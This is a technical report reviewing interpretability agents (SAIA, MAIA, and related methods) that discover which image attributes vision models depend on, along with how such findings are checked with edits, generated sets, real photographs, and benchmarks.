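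Ten rounds cost about $3. Each round takes 10–20 minutes with a single graphics card, and a typical run lasts 20 to 80 minutes. Examining all 1,000 ImageNet classes at three 15-minute rounds each would take 750 hours, or about a month on one machine, and cost perhaps $900. The researcher who judged Neuhaus and colleagues' pictures covered the same number of classes in 13 hours. An agent is therefore cheap to run on one class, but a quick look by a person can still be the better way to choose which classes the agent should examine.

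Passing the test in step 5 means that the conclusion helps predict the scores, but the named attribute may not be the cause. Suppose that bright light adds 0.46 to the vase score and flowers add only 0.07, as in the earlier example. If the generator makes nine of the ten flower pictures bright but only three of the others, the gap between the groups will be

0.07 + 0.46 × (0.9 − 0.3) = 0.35

The loop might stop there and report flowers, even though they account for only a fifth of the gap. Editing the same pictures, which SAIA can do in step 2, would separate the two causes better than generating new pictures.

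The loop can also stop before it has found every attribute a model depends on. In artificial models where either of two attributes was enough for a high score, SAIA usually missed at least one of them. Li and colleagues think this is because the search ends once it has found one attribute that predicts the scores. To get a fuller list, a user could run SAIA again with instructions to keep the attribute it already found fixed.

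### What SAIA found

Li and colleagues used SAIA on two widely used models.

| Model | Target class | Attribute that SAIA reported |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Teacher | Classroom background |
| CLIP | Scientist | Traditional laboratory |
| YOLOv8 | Pedestrian | Crosswalk |
| YOLOv8 | Biker | View from behind or at 45 degrees |

These attributes also predicted which way scores would differ on real photographs. Li and colleagues say nobody had documented these dependences before.

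Some of these findings should worry a user more than others. A classroom is good evidence that an adult is a teacher, and someone searching for pictures of teachers may be happy to get classrooms. Li and colleagues leave it to the user to judge whether such a dependence is a problem. However, people can be pedestrians without a crosswalk nearby, and drivers may least expect those who cross elsewhere. YOLOv8 may still detect these people despite giving them lower scores, so the next step would be to count missed detections at the threshold a vehicle uses.

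The biker's angle is the kind of attribute that Broden omits, but SAIA could propose it and ask for pictures that showed it.

### Where SAIA's hypotheses come from

SAIA doesn't need a person to list attributes for each class, and Li and colleagues describe it as able to find dependences "without prior assumptions about the relevant features". But its instructions, its language model and the photographs it processes make it more likely to propose some attributes than others.

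The instructions name four categories of bias:

- *Contextual:* the setting or environment.
- *Demographic:* race, gender, age and so on.
- *Technical:* lighting, angle, scale or image quality.
- *Spurious:* correlations between the class and irrelevant features.

SAIA's instructions also give two example conclusions: that a dog classifier prefers white dogs and that a surfboard classifier prefers beaches. These are sensible hints, and the technical category may have helped SAIA find the biker's angle. But some of the artificial models in Li and colleagues' tests depended on the colour white or a beach setting, so the instructions gave SAIA examples of the kind of answer it was meant to find. MAIA's instructions for finding biases are similar, and mention gender, ethnicity, context and breed.

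Examples in the agent's instructions can also affect its experiments. When Rott Shaham and colleagues replaced GPT-4V with two weaker models, LLaVA-Next and Gemini 1.0 Pro, both often copied the sample code and generated "a dog standing on the grass" instead of designing a new test. SAIA's sample code changes the season, the time of day and the weather. A stronger model is less likely to copy it, but running SAIA again with different examples would show whether the choice of examples affects its conclusions.

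*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) presents HYVE, a related agent that examines components inside a language model. HYVE doesn't see the list of possible roles while it forms a hypothesis, so it can describe the component freely before choosing a label. The same approach would suit SAIA, which could work without its four categories in the first round and receive them later as a reminder of what it hasn't tried.

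The language model is the second source of ideas. Its training text often links teachers with classrooms, so it will readily suggest that a "teacher" score depends on a classroom, but it is less likely to suggest that the score depends on a faint border around the picture. Li and colleagues think that such prior beliefs, and the confirmation bias they can cause, probably explain why SAIA did worse on artificial models with unusual dependencies, such as an apron detector that gives higher scores when the wearer is a man.

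The SAIA paper checked whether the agent repeated itself by comparing the hypotheses it generated for each model. Their average similarity was 0.073, on a scale where identical sentences score 1. By comparison, descriptions of the true dependences in all 130 artificial models, which covered many different objects, had an average similarity of 0.094. SAIA's hypotheses therefore varied a lot, but a varied set of hypotheses about settings, clothes and lighting can still omit other attributes, such as JPEG compression.

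The third source is the exemplars, the only one of the three that reflects the examined model's behaviour before any experiment. SAIA takes them from ImageNet, which may not resemble the model's training photographs. ImageNet has no "teacher" class among its 1,000, so the top ImageNet photographs for that word may show classrooms more clearly than teachers. A hospital tag from an X-ray collection won't appear at all. For the dog experiment, Rott Shaham and colleagues gave MAIA exemplars from the classifier's own unbalanced data, which is a better choice whenever those images are available.

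Low-scoring images would help the agent too. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026), a study of neurons in the monkey visual cortex, uses the images that most excite and most suppress a neuron. A language model turns descriptions of both groups into a hypothesis, which the researchers test by generating new images and running them through a computer model of the neurons. For a vase classifier, the lowest-scoring vases might reveal that dim light lowers the score, which an agent could easily miss if it saw only fifteen brightly lit exemplars.

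### What the image tools can test

SAIA's image tools take written instructions, so it can request a blurry photograph but cannot set the compression to an exact level. SAIA is also told to use only the functions provided. An investigator who suspects compression, colour balance or a printed tag could add a function that changes only that property. This is easy to do, but the investigator must first have thought of the attribute.

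The tools can also fail to vary an attribute that the agent hasn't mentioned. The image generator almost always drew a man when SAIA prompted it for "a person wearing a tie". If 95% of such pictures show men, a set of ten will contain no women about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ = 0.60). The agent would then have no evidence that gender affects the score.

Li and colleagues tested this with an artificial tie detector that depended on the wearer being a man. They changed "a person" to "a man" in some requests and to "a woman" in the rest, using five proportions. SAIA found the dependence every time, but it needed more rounds when the generator produced more men than women. In another test, they replaced half of SAIA's image requests with empty text, which produced unrelated pictures. SAIA detected the problem in 80% of the affected trials and ignored the bad pictures or changed its approach, for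 instance by editing an exemplar.

These tests are encouraging, but unrelated pictures are easy to spot. It is much harder to notice when a generator draws the requested flowers but also makes the room slightly brighter. Better image generators will follow instructions more closely, but such associations may remain. Measuring brightness and sharpness would help here, as it does with photographs.

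### Newer methods and other ways to get ideas

Many of the agents from 2026 examine language models, but their procedures are similar. The agent in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), which uses Claude Opus 4.1, writes three to five plausible hypotheses before each new set of experiments, so it always has alternatives to compare. InterpAgent, from *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), links every hypothesis to specific tests and records the results. For a vision model, such a record would show an auditor which attributes the agent had tested and rejected, and which it had never considered.

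*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SIEVE, which uses a fixed procedure instead of an agent that chooses its own experiments. SIEVE groups the image areas that strongly activate a unit and uses CLIP to find the two closest phrases for each group. It then generates pictures from each phrase and checks how often they activate the unit. For one unit, CLIP matched areas of the photographs to both "curly dense coat" and "small round beards". The activation rate was 0.98 for pictures generated from the first phrase and 0.26 for those from the second, so SIEVE could reject the second.

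SIEVE's labels had an average activation rate of 86%, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect's labels from the same list of 3,000 common words. SIEVE rejects bad labels using the same measure, which probably accounts for part of this advantage. Its generated pictures can show that a label is wrong, but SIEVE still can't propose one that isn't on its prepared list.

Another way to generate hypotheses is to change the examined model's activations. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) strengthens one sparse feature in the image-processing part of a vision-language model, and the model then describes the result in words. This avoids some of the bias of looking only at the images that activate a feature most, and it reveals simpler visual features that those images can obscure. An agent could use these descriptions as extra hypotheses, though only for attributes that the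 model can put into words.

Researchers can also search for influential changes first and name them afterwards. *Visual Persuasion* (Cherep et al., 2026) studied how vision-language models choose between two images when shopping, selecting a job candidate, or looking for a house or hotel. A language model suggested edits to a picture, an image editor made them, and a judge model compared the result with earlier versions and gave comments that guided the next edits. The edits were meant to change the presentation while keeping the same product, person or building.

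Across nine models, simply asking for a more appealing version of the picture raised its chance of being selected by roughly 0.2 to 0.4 over the original's. Two of the three search methods often added another 0.1 to 0.3. Another program then described the differences between the original and final pictures and grouped them into themes. For houses, the themes included twilight lighting and lush landscaping.

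Cherep and colleagues tested the themes by asking the image editor to apply them to the original pictures. For hotels and houses, this moved the models' choices closer to those for the fully optimised pictures. For products, it worked less well than the simple request, possibly because different kinds of product need different changes and a theme that describes the whole collection may not suit each kind.

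The three search methods found similar themes, but they all used the same image editor and the same judge, Gemini 3 Flash, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a wide search than it seems. Some edits also changed more than the presentation. For example, putting a job candidate in formal business clothes could reasonably affect a decision, and Cherep and colleagues accept that the boundary between presentation and relevant content is sometimes unclear. The work took over 1.8 million requests to AI models and produced more than 125,000 images. SAIA needs far less computation to examine a single class, but this kind of search can combine many small changes that an agent might not test together.

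Candidates can also come from the model's own features, leaving the agent to name them. *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) starts with a large collection of features from a sparse autoencoder. It trains a small bottleneck model to imitate an existing classifier, repeatedly adding the feature that best explains the remaining differences between the two. An agent in the style of MAIA can then name the few dozen selected features by experiment, which would be too expensive to do for thousands.

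This combination makes the agent less dependent on its own ideas, because the features come from activations and the classifier's behaviour determines which ones to examine. It still cannot find an attribute that the autoencoder hasn't separated from others, and the agent may misname a feature whose effect is hard to see. Stammer and colleagues recommend that a person check the names and whether each concept makes sense for the task, since an accurately named feature can still be a shortcut.

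## Checking whether a proposed attribute is right

A proposed attribute needs the same checks whether it came from a concept list, a person looking at exemplars or an agent. Suppose someone proposes that a classifier gives higher scores to vases with flowers. An investigator can edit flowers into and out of photographs, generate new pictures with and without them, or compare real photographs that weren't used to form the hypothesis. These checks fail for different reasons, so using all of them is better than repeating one.

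### Editing the same photograph

A paired edit directly follows the definition of dependence by comparing a photograph with a copy in which only the proposed attribute has changed. The investigator scores both versions and averages the differences over many photographs, then repeats this with an unrelated edit of about the same size as a control. If erasing the flowers lowers the score by 0.12 on average, and erasing a cup from the same pictures lowers it by 0.04, the estimated effect of the flowers is 0.08.

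Pairs also require far fewer images. Suppose the scores of different photographs have a standard deviation of 0.20, but the differences within pairs, after subtracting the control, have a standard deviation of 0.08. With 25 pairs, the standard error of the average difference is 0.08/√25 = 0.016. Two separate groups of photographs would need about 310 images each for the same precision.

A model may depend on a cue even if editing that cue leaves the score unchanged, because another cue may be enough on its own. Ding, Ramadwar and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing*, edit the evidence that a vision-language model cites for its answer, then check whether its new answer and explanation fit the edited image. In their example, a model recognises a car by its headlights, tyres and windscreen. Removing the headlights need not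 change the answer, since the tyres and windscreen remain. Their procedure can therefore edit two cited features in sequence, and the same approach works for a classifier with two suspected cues. They warn that passing their test shows only that the test detected no inconsistency.

### When the edit changes something else

Image editors often change more than the investigator asked for. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (Jung, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used InstructPix2Pix, the editor that MAIA uses, to change the apparent sex of people in two collections of face photographs. The editor tended to remove make-up when it changed feminine features, so a classifier that depended on make-up could appear to depend on sex. Jung and colleagues accepted changes in make-up to avoid losing too many images, so their image pairs cannot fully separate the effect of make-up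 from that of sex.

Five people judged every pair, and the researchers kept only those that at least three called correct. This left 230 of 720 pairs from one collection and 144 of 632 from the other. Five new judges then checked the kept pairs and found that the apparent sex had changed correctly in 97% and 99% of them, while hair colour and smiling had stayed the same in 96% and 94% on average.

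Human checking helps, but here it removed more than two thirds of the edits. The remaining photographs may be the easiest to edit, such as clear portraits from the front. An investigator should report how many edits failed and check whether the original photographs used for those edits had unusual scores.

Part of the problem comes from a guidance setting in many editors, which determines how strongly the new image follows the requested description. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) points out that guidance usually strengthens all the described attributes together, including those that should stay fixed. It proposes a separate setting for the attributes that should change. *An Interpretable Local Editing Model for Counterfactual Medical Image Generation* (2026) instead restricts the edit to a chosen region. This protects the rest of the image, but the editor can still make unwanted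 changes inside the region.

Ding and colleagues check their edits automatically:

1. A language model reads the editing instruction and identifies the target object.

2. Two vision programs find and outline the object. They use the original image if the edit changes or removes the object, and the edited image if it adds one.

3. Another program lines up the two images and marks the pixels where the colour, edges or local structure differ by more than a set amount.

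4. The edit passes if more than 10% of the pixels inside the outline have changed and fewer than 30% of those outside it.

An edit that fails gets a second attempt, which rescues about 20% of the failures. The researchers exclude the rest.

The 30% limit is loose. If flowers fill a tenth of a photograph, an edit can pass even if it changes an area outside them equal to almost 27% of the photograph, nearly three times the area of the flowers. A faint brightening of the whole room could also pass, because each pixel might change by less than the set amount. Comparing the overall brightness, sharpness and colour balance of the two versions as well can help catch such changes.

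Another check is to repeat the edits with a second editor. When Ding and colleagues did this for one model, the average consistency score changed by only 0.01. Replacing the language model that chose the features and judged the answers changed the score by 0.06 to 0.08. But an average can stay the same even if individual edits differ, so this doesn't mean that any single edit is reliable.

### Generated sets and the predictiveness score

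Some attributes are hard to edit. Turning a biker seen from the front into the same biker seen from behind means redrawing most of the picture. It is easier to generate a separate set of biker images for each angle and compare their scores.

Li and colleagues summarise such a comparison with a *predictiveness score*, the share of new images on which an explanation correctly predicts a high or low model score. As in SAIA's own test, they generate ten images that should score high and ten that should score low. A threshold then divides the model's actual scores into high and low:

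predictiveness = (number of correct predictions) / (number of images)

Suppose nine of ten vases with flowers score above the threshold, and eight of ten vases without flowers score below it. The explanation is then correct for 17 of 20 images, so its predictiveness score is 0.85, compared with an average of 0.5 for random guessing.

A score of 17 out of 20 images is enough to reject guessing, which would do that well or better only about once in 800 tests. But it gives only a rough estimate of how often the explanation is right, with a 95% interval from about 64% to 95%. One test of this size cannot reliably distinguish an explanation that is right 85% of the time from one that is right 75% of the time.

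Picking the highest-scoring of several explanations also inflates its score. If ten explanations are each right 75% of the time, the highest score will average about 89%. The investigator should therefore test the chosen explanation again on new images and report only that result.

A wrong attribute can also get a high predictiveness score. In the earlier example, the generator made nine of the ten flower pictures bright, but only three of the other ten. If the classifier responds only to brightness, "flowers" still correctly predicts nine high scores and seven low ones, which gives it a predictiveness score of 16/20, or 0.80.

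The predictiveness score can also be low when the attribute has a real effect. If flowers raise the model's average score from 0.70 to 0.90 and the threshold is 0.50, all twenty images count as high, so only ten predictions are correct and the predictiveness score is 0.5. The investigator should therefore report the average scores of the two groups alongside the predictiveness score, and choose the threshold before seeing the test results.

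Writing ten scene descriptions and using each twice, once with flowers and once without, makes the two groups more alike. Somebody should then check the pictures, because image generators make mistakes. Rott Shaham and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion often attached attributes to the wrong part of a picture, so a request for a red vase on a white table might produce a white vase on a red table. The person checking should not see the model's scores, since it is tempting to discard a picture as badly drawn when its score is inconvenient.

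### Real photographs

Even well-matched generated pictures may not resemble the photographs a model will encounter in use, so Li and colleagues collected real images with and without the attributes SAIA had reported. The table gives the average model score with and without the attribute for each of the five target classes they checked.

| Model and target class | Generated images | Gap | Real images | Gap |
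|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, teacher | 0.22 / 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.25 / 0.23 | 0.02 |
| CLIP, scientist | 0.22 / 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.21 / 0.17 | 0.04 |
| CLIP, wine glass | 0.27 / 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.21 / 0.20 | 0.01 |
| YOLOv8, biker | 0.35 / 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.18 / 0.03 | 0.15 |
| YOLOv8, pedestrian | 0.54 / 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.49 / 0.07 | 0.42 |

All five gaps have the same direction on real images as on generated ones, which Li and colleagues call strong support for the match between the two. That seems fair for the direction of the gaps but not for their size, since all three CLIP gaps are smaller on real images and both YOLOv8 gaps are larger.

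The wine-glass result is particularly weak. Because the averages are rounded, the gap of 0.01 could be anything from just above zero to almost 0.02. Li and colleagues don't report how many photographs they used or how much the scores varied, so we can't tell whether this gap, or the teacher's gap of 0.02, is larger than expected by chance.

The pedestrian gap doubles from 0.21 to 0.42, but this is not necessarily stronger evidence for the crosswalk. The whole increase comes from images without the attribute, whose average falls from 0.33 to 0.07. The average for images with the attribute also falls slightly, which alone would narrow the gap. Real photographs without crosswalks may show people who are further away, partly hidden or poorly lit. The researchers selected these photographs rather than editing them, so the gap measures correlation.

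"Crosswalk" also simplifies what SAIA reported. On a poster about the work, Li and colleagues give its conclusion as "side-view walking poses in urban crossing contexts". The pose, the viewing angle and the street could each affect the score. Painting the crosswalk out of real photographs would test its effect while keeping the person the same.

Jung and colleagues found a case where edited and unedited photographs led to different conclusions. Their ordinary classifier for blond hair changed its answer in 10.3% of pairs when the editor changed the person's apparent sex. A second classifier, trained to give both versions the same answer, changed its answer in only 2.5% of pairs. On the unedited photographs, however, the second classifier treated men and women with the same true hair colour more differently. The rates at which it gave a particular answer for the two groups differed by 51 percentage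 points, compared with 47 for the ordinary classifier.

Jung and colleagues explain that a classifier may use a feature such as hair length, which is correlated with sex but which the edit is meant to leave unchanged. A gap measured on real photographs can therefore remain large after a model has almost stopped depending on the edited attribute. Real photographs can show whether a problem occurs outside artificial images, but edits are better for identifying its cause.

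### Units with a known answer

These checks apply to one finding at a time. To learn how often a method is right, researchers need to test it on models whose dependences they already know, such as the models with planted signals in X-rays.

Rott Shaham and colleagues built 85 artificial units to test MAIA. Each unit used an object detector that searches for whatever a text description names. Some units responded to a single concept, such as stripes, some to either of two concepts, such as trains or instruments, and some to one concept only when another was present, such as a dog with a leash. The concepts came from people's descriptions of units in real networks.

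Human judges saw the true label of a unit and descriptions from two sources, then chose the description that matched the label better.

| Comparison | Share of choices |
|---|---|
| MAIA preferred over MILAN | 73% |
| MAIA preferred over human experts | 53% |
| Human experts preferred over MILAN | 83% |

MAIA clearly did better than MILAN, but these percentages are not accuracy rates, because one description of a unit wins even when both are poor.

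The comparison with experts is best treated as a tie. The experts labelled only a quarter of the units, or about 21. With ten judges for each comparison, that gives roughly 210 choices, and a result of 53% could easily occur if neither source were better. (The paper reports a much smaller margin of error.)

The other two results suggest that the experts were better. MAIA beat MILAN by about 2.7 to 1, while the experts beat MILAN by about 4.9 to 1. If preferences were consistent across comparisons, MAIA should have beaten the experts only 2.7 / (2.7 + 4.9), or 36%, of the time. Differences between the quarter of units that the experts labelled and the rest may explain the mismatch.

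### SAIA's 130 artificial models

For SAIA, Li and colleagues built 130 models that recognise an object but give a lower score when a chosen attribute is missing. One is a vase detector that depends on flowers. The models cover 18 kinds of dependence: five colours, two materials, six settings, two genders, two age groups, and a mixed group of object states, such as a kite in flight or an open umbrella.

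Each model combines an object detector with a second program that checks for the attribute. For a bird detector that depends on a beach, the score works as follows:

- If there is no bird, the score is a random number between 0 and 0.1.
- If there is a bird on a beach, the score is the object detector's usual score.
- If there is a bird somewhere else, the model reduces that score.

The paper is inconsistent about the size of the reduction. It describes multiplying the score by a strength parameter, α, which would make the dependence weaker as α rises, but it labels an α of 0.9 "strong" and 0.5 "weak". Li and colleagues' poster multiplies by 1 − α instead, which fits those labels, so this report uses them.

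With the poster's formula, a bird that scores 0.80 on a beach scores 0.08 elsewhere in the strong version and 0.40 in the weak one. The strong version scores a bird away from the beach much like an image with no bird. Many real dependences may be subtler. On generated images, YOLOv8's average score for pedestrians without the reported attribute was 61% of its average for pedestrians with it, a smaller reduction than in the weak models.

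Li and colleagues compared SAIA with three alternatives. The first described only the highest-scoring images, as MILAN does. The second was an agent like MAIA, with the same tools and language model as SAIA but no final test of its conclusion. The third ran ten such agents and kept the explanation with the highest predictiveness score.

SAIA's predictiveness scores rose over successive rounds and ended higher than those of all three alternatives, for both strong and weak dependences. They also came close to the scores of the true descriptions. Even a true description can score below 1, because the generator may produce a poor image or the attribute detector may make a mistake.

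GPT-4 compared the explanations with the planted answers. For the strong models, it preferred SAIA's explanation to a simpler method's 59–62% of the time, depending on the method. It preferred SAIA's less often for the weak models. Testing its own conclusions therefore seems to help SAIA, but even for the strong models, GPT-4 chose the simpler method's explanation in about 40% of comparisons.

The benchmark also includes models that reverse familiar associations, such as a suit detector that responds more strongly to women and a glasses detector that responds more strongly to younger people. Li and colleagues call these models *counterfactual*. SAIA's predictiveness scores were lower on them but still improved over the rounds.

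The language model's expectations are a likely cause, as the SAIA paper suggests, but the image generator may also contribute. If the generator has trouble drawing the less familiar combinations, even the true description will get a lower predictiveness score. The fairest measure would be how far SAIA's score falls below the true description's score on each group of models.

### Two attributes at once

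Li and colleagues built ten more models that each depended on two attributes. Five required both attributes for a high score, and the other five required only one. The table shows how many of the five models fell into each category.

| Models and method | Found both | Found one | Found neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both required, MAIA-style agent | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Both required, SAIA | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Either sufficient, MAIA-style agent | 0 | 2 | 3 |
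| Either sufficient, SAIA | 1 | 1 | 3 |

SAIA was much better when a model required both attributes. Its final test helps here because it can include pictures with only one of them. If the model requires a bench to be wooden and on a beach, a wooden bench in a city will get a low score, which shows that "wooden" is an incomplete explanation.

When either attribute was enough, SAIA did hardly better than the simpler agent. It found neither attribute in three of its four failures, so the suggestion that it stops searching after finding one can explain only the remaining failure. For a bench detector that responded to wood or a beach, SAIA reported a preference for "traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings". Park benches are often wooden, so this description was related to a correct answer but didn't identify it.

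Such a detector's scores show why the task is difficult. Suppose the object detector gives every bench a score of 0.80, and the model reduces this to 0.08 when both attributes are missing.

| | Beach | City |
|---|---|---|
| Wooden bench | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Metal bench | 0.80 | 0.08 |

If an investigator starts with a wooden bench on a beach, the score falls only when both the material and the setting change. It therefore makes sense to test all four combinations whenever two attributes seem plausible, even if each appears irrelevant when edited alone.

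The test included only five models of each kind, so these percentages could change considerably in a larger one. The difference between the two kinds is still useful because it shows a weakness that an average over the whole benchmark would hide.

### What planted dependences cannot test

In SAIA's benchmark, programs check for attributes using text descriptions or labels for age and gender. Every planted attribute therefore has a name that a language model can use, so the benchmark cannot test whether SAIA would find an attribute that nobody has named.

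Rott Shaham and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for their artificial units. Some real units detect edges, or a pattern of spokes shared by flower petals and bicycle wheels, which their text-guided detector cannot imitate. They also checked by hand that the detector could recognise every concept they used, which made the correct answers more reliable but excluded the cases where words are least helpful.

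SAIA's benchmark has no category for lighting, camera angle, blur or compression, even though these attributes have names. The benchmark therefore cannot be used to measure how often SAIA would find attributes like the biker's angle, which it reported for YOLOv8. A harder test would be to see what SAIA reports for networks trained on photographs whose compression settings match their classes, like the networks of Stojnić and colleagues.

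All 130 models also have a planted dependence, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often SAIA reports a dependence where none exists. This matters because SAIA is instructed to find biases and returns its best explanation after ten rounds even if none has passed its test. Adding models without planted dependences would help, but their object detector is a real network and may have dependences that nobody planted. If an agent found one of these, its correct answer would look like a mistake.

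The predictiveness score has another problem as a measure of SAIA's success, because SAIA uses a very similar test to decide when to stop. SAIA can revise an explanation until it separates two generated groups, and the final evaluation also compares two generated groups. The same association between flowers and bright rooms could make both tests give misleading results.

Two facts weigh against dismissing the results on these grounds. The best-of-ten alternative also selected its answer by predictiveness score, yet it did worse than SAIA. Li and colleagues list different image generators for SAIA's own test and the final evaluation. But GPT-4's comparison with the planted answers is more independent, so the modest preference of 59–62% deserves more weight than a high predictiveness score.

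### When the image generator fails

Li and colleagues ran tests with an unreliable image generator, which provide some evidence about SAIA's robustness. In the trials with empty image requests, SAIA missed the problem 20% of the time, even though the pictures were unrelated to what it had asked for.

SAIA always found the tie detector's preference for men, even when every request for "a person" produced a man. This was possible because the manipulation changed only those words, so a request that mentioned a woman would still have produced one.

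This shows that SAIA can overcome a biased default if it tries varying the attribute, but it doesn't show what happens when a generator links two attributes regardless of the wording. To test that, researchers could plant a dependence on brightness in a vision model, make the generator brighten every picture with flowers, and see whether SAIA reports flowers or brightness.

Some failures also depend on which edit the agent requests. Rott Shaham and colleagues found that InstructPix2Pix had trouble with unusual changes, such as replacing a person with a vase, and with changes described relative to other objects in the picture. An investigator often needs such edits to separate attributes that normally occur together, so the failures may be most common in the most informative experiments.

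### Agents that may already know the answer

Researchers can also test an agent by asking it to reproduce published findings. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* examines this approach for language models, so its results may not fully carry over to vision. Its agent described the roles of components that earlier researchers had studied in six tasks, and another language model compared these descriptions with the published ones.

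The agent seemed to do fairly well, but a much simpler system that interpreted a fixed set of experimental results in a single pass was about as accurate. Both systems used Claude Opus 4.1, and the agent averaged 14.2 tool calls for each component. Comparing only the final answers does not account for whether an agent tested its ideas on new examples, but a long investigation is not in itself evidence of a better explanation.

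There is more evidence in vision that experiments help. MAIA chose better units for the dog classifier than the same language model did from captions alone, and SAIA beat the alternative that only described exemplars. A one-pass system is still worth including in every comparison, since it takes little compute and might do just as well.

Published answers can also be wrong or incomplete. An earlier study described one component as attending to the previous word or word fragment. On 150 new pieces of text, the previous word or fragment received the component's highest attention only 42% of the time. An agent that gave a more accurate description could lose marks for disagreeing with the published one.

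A more serious problem is that the answer may have been in the language model's training data. When the researchers asked Claude about one of the six tasks, it listed the published components and their roles without running any experiments. During the analysis it hadn't mentioned recognising the task, and most of its explanations didn't use the published terms. GPT-5, which judged the explanations, also showed signs of prior exposure to the published result.

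To test whether the agent was using its evidence at all, the researchers mixed the experimental results with randomly shuffled ones. Accuracy fell substantially once shuffled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, so memory alone cannot explain the agent's performance. Smaller proportions of shuffled results had little effect, perhaps because the agent relied on memory or because the true pattern was still visible.

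The researchers propose a measure that doesn't need published answers. If an agent is right that two components do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. On this measure, the agent's groups of components were better than random ones but usually worse than the experts'. Higher scores also went with closer agreement with the experts in four of the five tasks tested. The predictiveness score for vision models doesn't need published answers either, because it compares an explanation with the model's behaviour.

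An agent's training data could similarly include facts about vision models. The link between bird feeders and the class "hummingbird" was published in 2022, so a language model that reports it today may be repeating its training data. SAIA's list of planted dependences is also public, and future language models may be trained on it. Planting unpublished combinations in new models avoids this problem.

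Shuffling is also a good control for vision agents. The investigator can run the agent again with the model's scores randomly reassigned among the images. If the agent still concludes that the teacher score depends on whether the image shows a classroom, that conclusion probably comes from the language model's prior association of teachers with classrooms rather than from the experiments.

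## Comparing what each method can find, and choosing between them

To find a dependence, a method has to propose the attribute, test it and express the result in words that a reader can understand. For a single search, the chance of success is

P(find) = P(propose) × P(detect, once proposed)

Here, a method detects a dependency only if it both tests for it and describes it. For example, an agent that tests the effect of a biker's angle but reports "city streets" has not detected the angle.

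For a prepared list, the first factor is 1 for every listed attribute and 0 for every other. More images and better statistics raise only the second factor, so they cannot help find an attribute that isn't listed.

Repeating an agent's runs makes it more likely to propose an attribute, unless its chance of doing so in each run is zero. As an invented example, suppose an agent proposes "flowers" in 20% of independent runs. The chance that it does so at least once in ten runs is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. If the agent's language model never suggests a hospital tag, the chance for the tag stays at zero however many runs there are.

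Suppose the agent detects flowers 70% of the time once it has proposed them. If failures are independent between runs, for example because one run happened to use a poor set of pictures, each run succeeds with probability 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, and the chance that at least one run in ten succeeds is 78%. But if the 70% is the chance that the image tool can make the change at all, the same obstacle affects every run, and the chance falls to 0.89 × 0.70, or 62%.

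An average proposal rate can also be misleading. If an agent proposes each of half the attributes in 40% of runs and never proposes the rest, the average is 20%, but it will propose only about half of all attributes in ten runs. It therefore makes sense to change the language model, instructions or exemplars between runs.

In the ten-run alternative to SAIA, Li and colleagues kept only the explanation with the highest predictiveness score. That is reasonable for choosing one explanation, but it can discard an attribute that only one run found. For a wide search, it is better to keep the candidates from all ten runs.

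### Six dependences and four methods

The table compares the methods on six kinds of dependence. If a method is likely to fail, its cell lists the step where it would fail. E marks entries based on at least one experiment, and R marks entries based on reasoning about how the method works.

| Dependence | Prepared list | Human inspection | Captions, clusters and features | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
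| A listed object, such as flowers | Found (E) | Found if the images show it (E) | Found (E) | Found (E) |
| An unlisted object, such as a hospital tag | Proposing (E) | Proposing, with some successes (E) | Proposing, if it is rare or captions omit it (R) | Proposing, if the exemplars lack it (R) |
| A combination, where either of two attributes is enough | Proposing, because there are too many pairs (R) | Testing, unless someone tries all four cases (R) | Testing, if it takes one attribute at a time (R) | Mostly missed (E) |
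| An unusual demographic link, such as higher apron scores for men | Found if gender is listed (R) | Proposing, because of expectations (R) | Found as a correlation (E) | Found less reliably (E) |
| Pose or camera angle | Proposing, with standard lists (R) | Found if the images vary (R) | Sometimes found (E) | Found (E) |
| An imperceptible trace, such as JPEG compression | Found if someone adds it (E) | Proposing (R) | Proposing from captions, expressing from features (R) | Proposing and testing (R) |

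Half of the table's 24 entries are based on reasoning alone. The other half are based on experiments that used different models, images and measures of success, so the table shows where a method is likely to fail but not which method has the highest success rate.

The hospital tag is hard for an inspector to find, partly because finding it depends heavily on the choice of images. Adebayo and colleagues advise anyone using heatmaps to check for a visible shortcut to choose images that contain the shortcut and compute the heatmap for the class associated with it. Someone who doesn't suspect a tag has no reason to do either. Methods that rely on captions can miss the tag if it is rare. SPELUNKA requires at least ten appearances, and Parent and colleagues used at most 2,000 images per query, so any tag in fewer than 0.5% of the images is ruled out.

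Captions did better on people and poses. For the query "person", the share of images captioned "Asian man" was 16.9 percentage points higher among one model's top results than in the whole collection, and 11.9 points higher in a second collection of faces. The share captioned "looking directly" differed by about five points in both. A captioner would be less likely to mention a change in camera height.

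*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) avoids captions by looking for shortcuts among directions in a trained model's activations, without labels for the shortcut. Engineers can use the resulting vector to correct the model before anyone has named what it represents, but people still need to know what it represents to decide whether the dependence is harmful.

### Present in the network but not used

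The table covers missed attributes, but a method can also report an attribute that the model doesn't use. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) argue that correlations often cause this error when a method tests concepts one at a time. They criticise both concept activation vectors and *linear probes*, which are simple models trained to predict a concept from a layer's activations.

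Their method, ICON, considers all the listed concepts and the class together, and divides up the variance of a layer's activations:

(shares of the listed concepts) + (share of the class) + (unexplained share) = 1

When two concepts could account for the same variance, ICON assigns it to the one that contributes more. To test this, Rane and colleagues trained a skin-cancer classifier on images without an artificial microscope-lens mark, so it could not have learned to use the mark as a sign of melanoma. They then analyzed the classifier using images in which the mark appeared increasingly often with melanoma. The linear probe gave the mark up to 12% of the total importance, while ICON gave it less than 1% in the last two layers.

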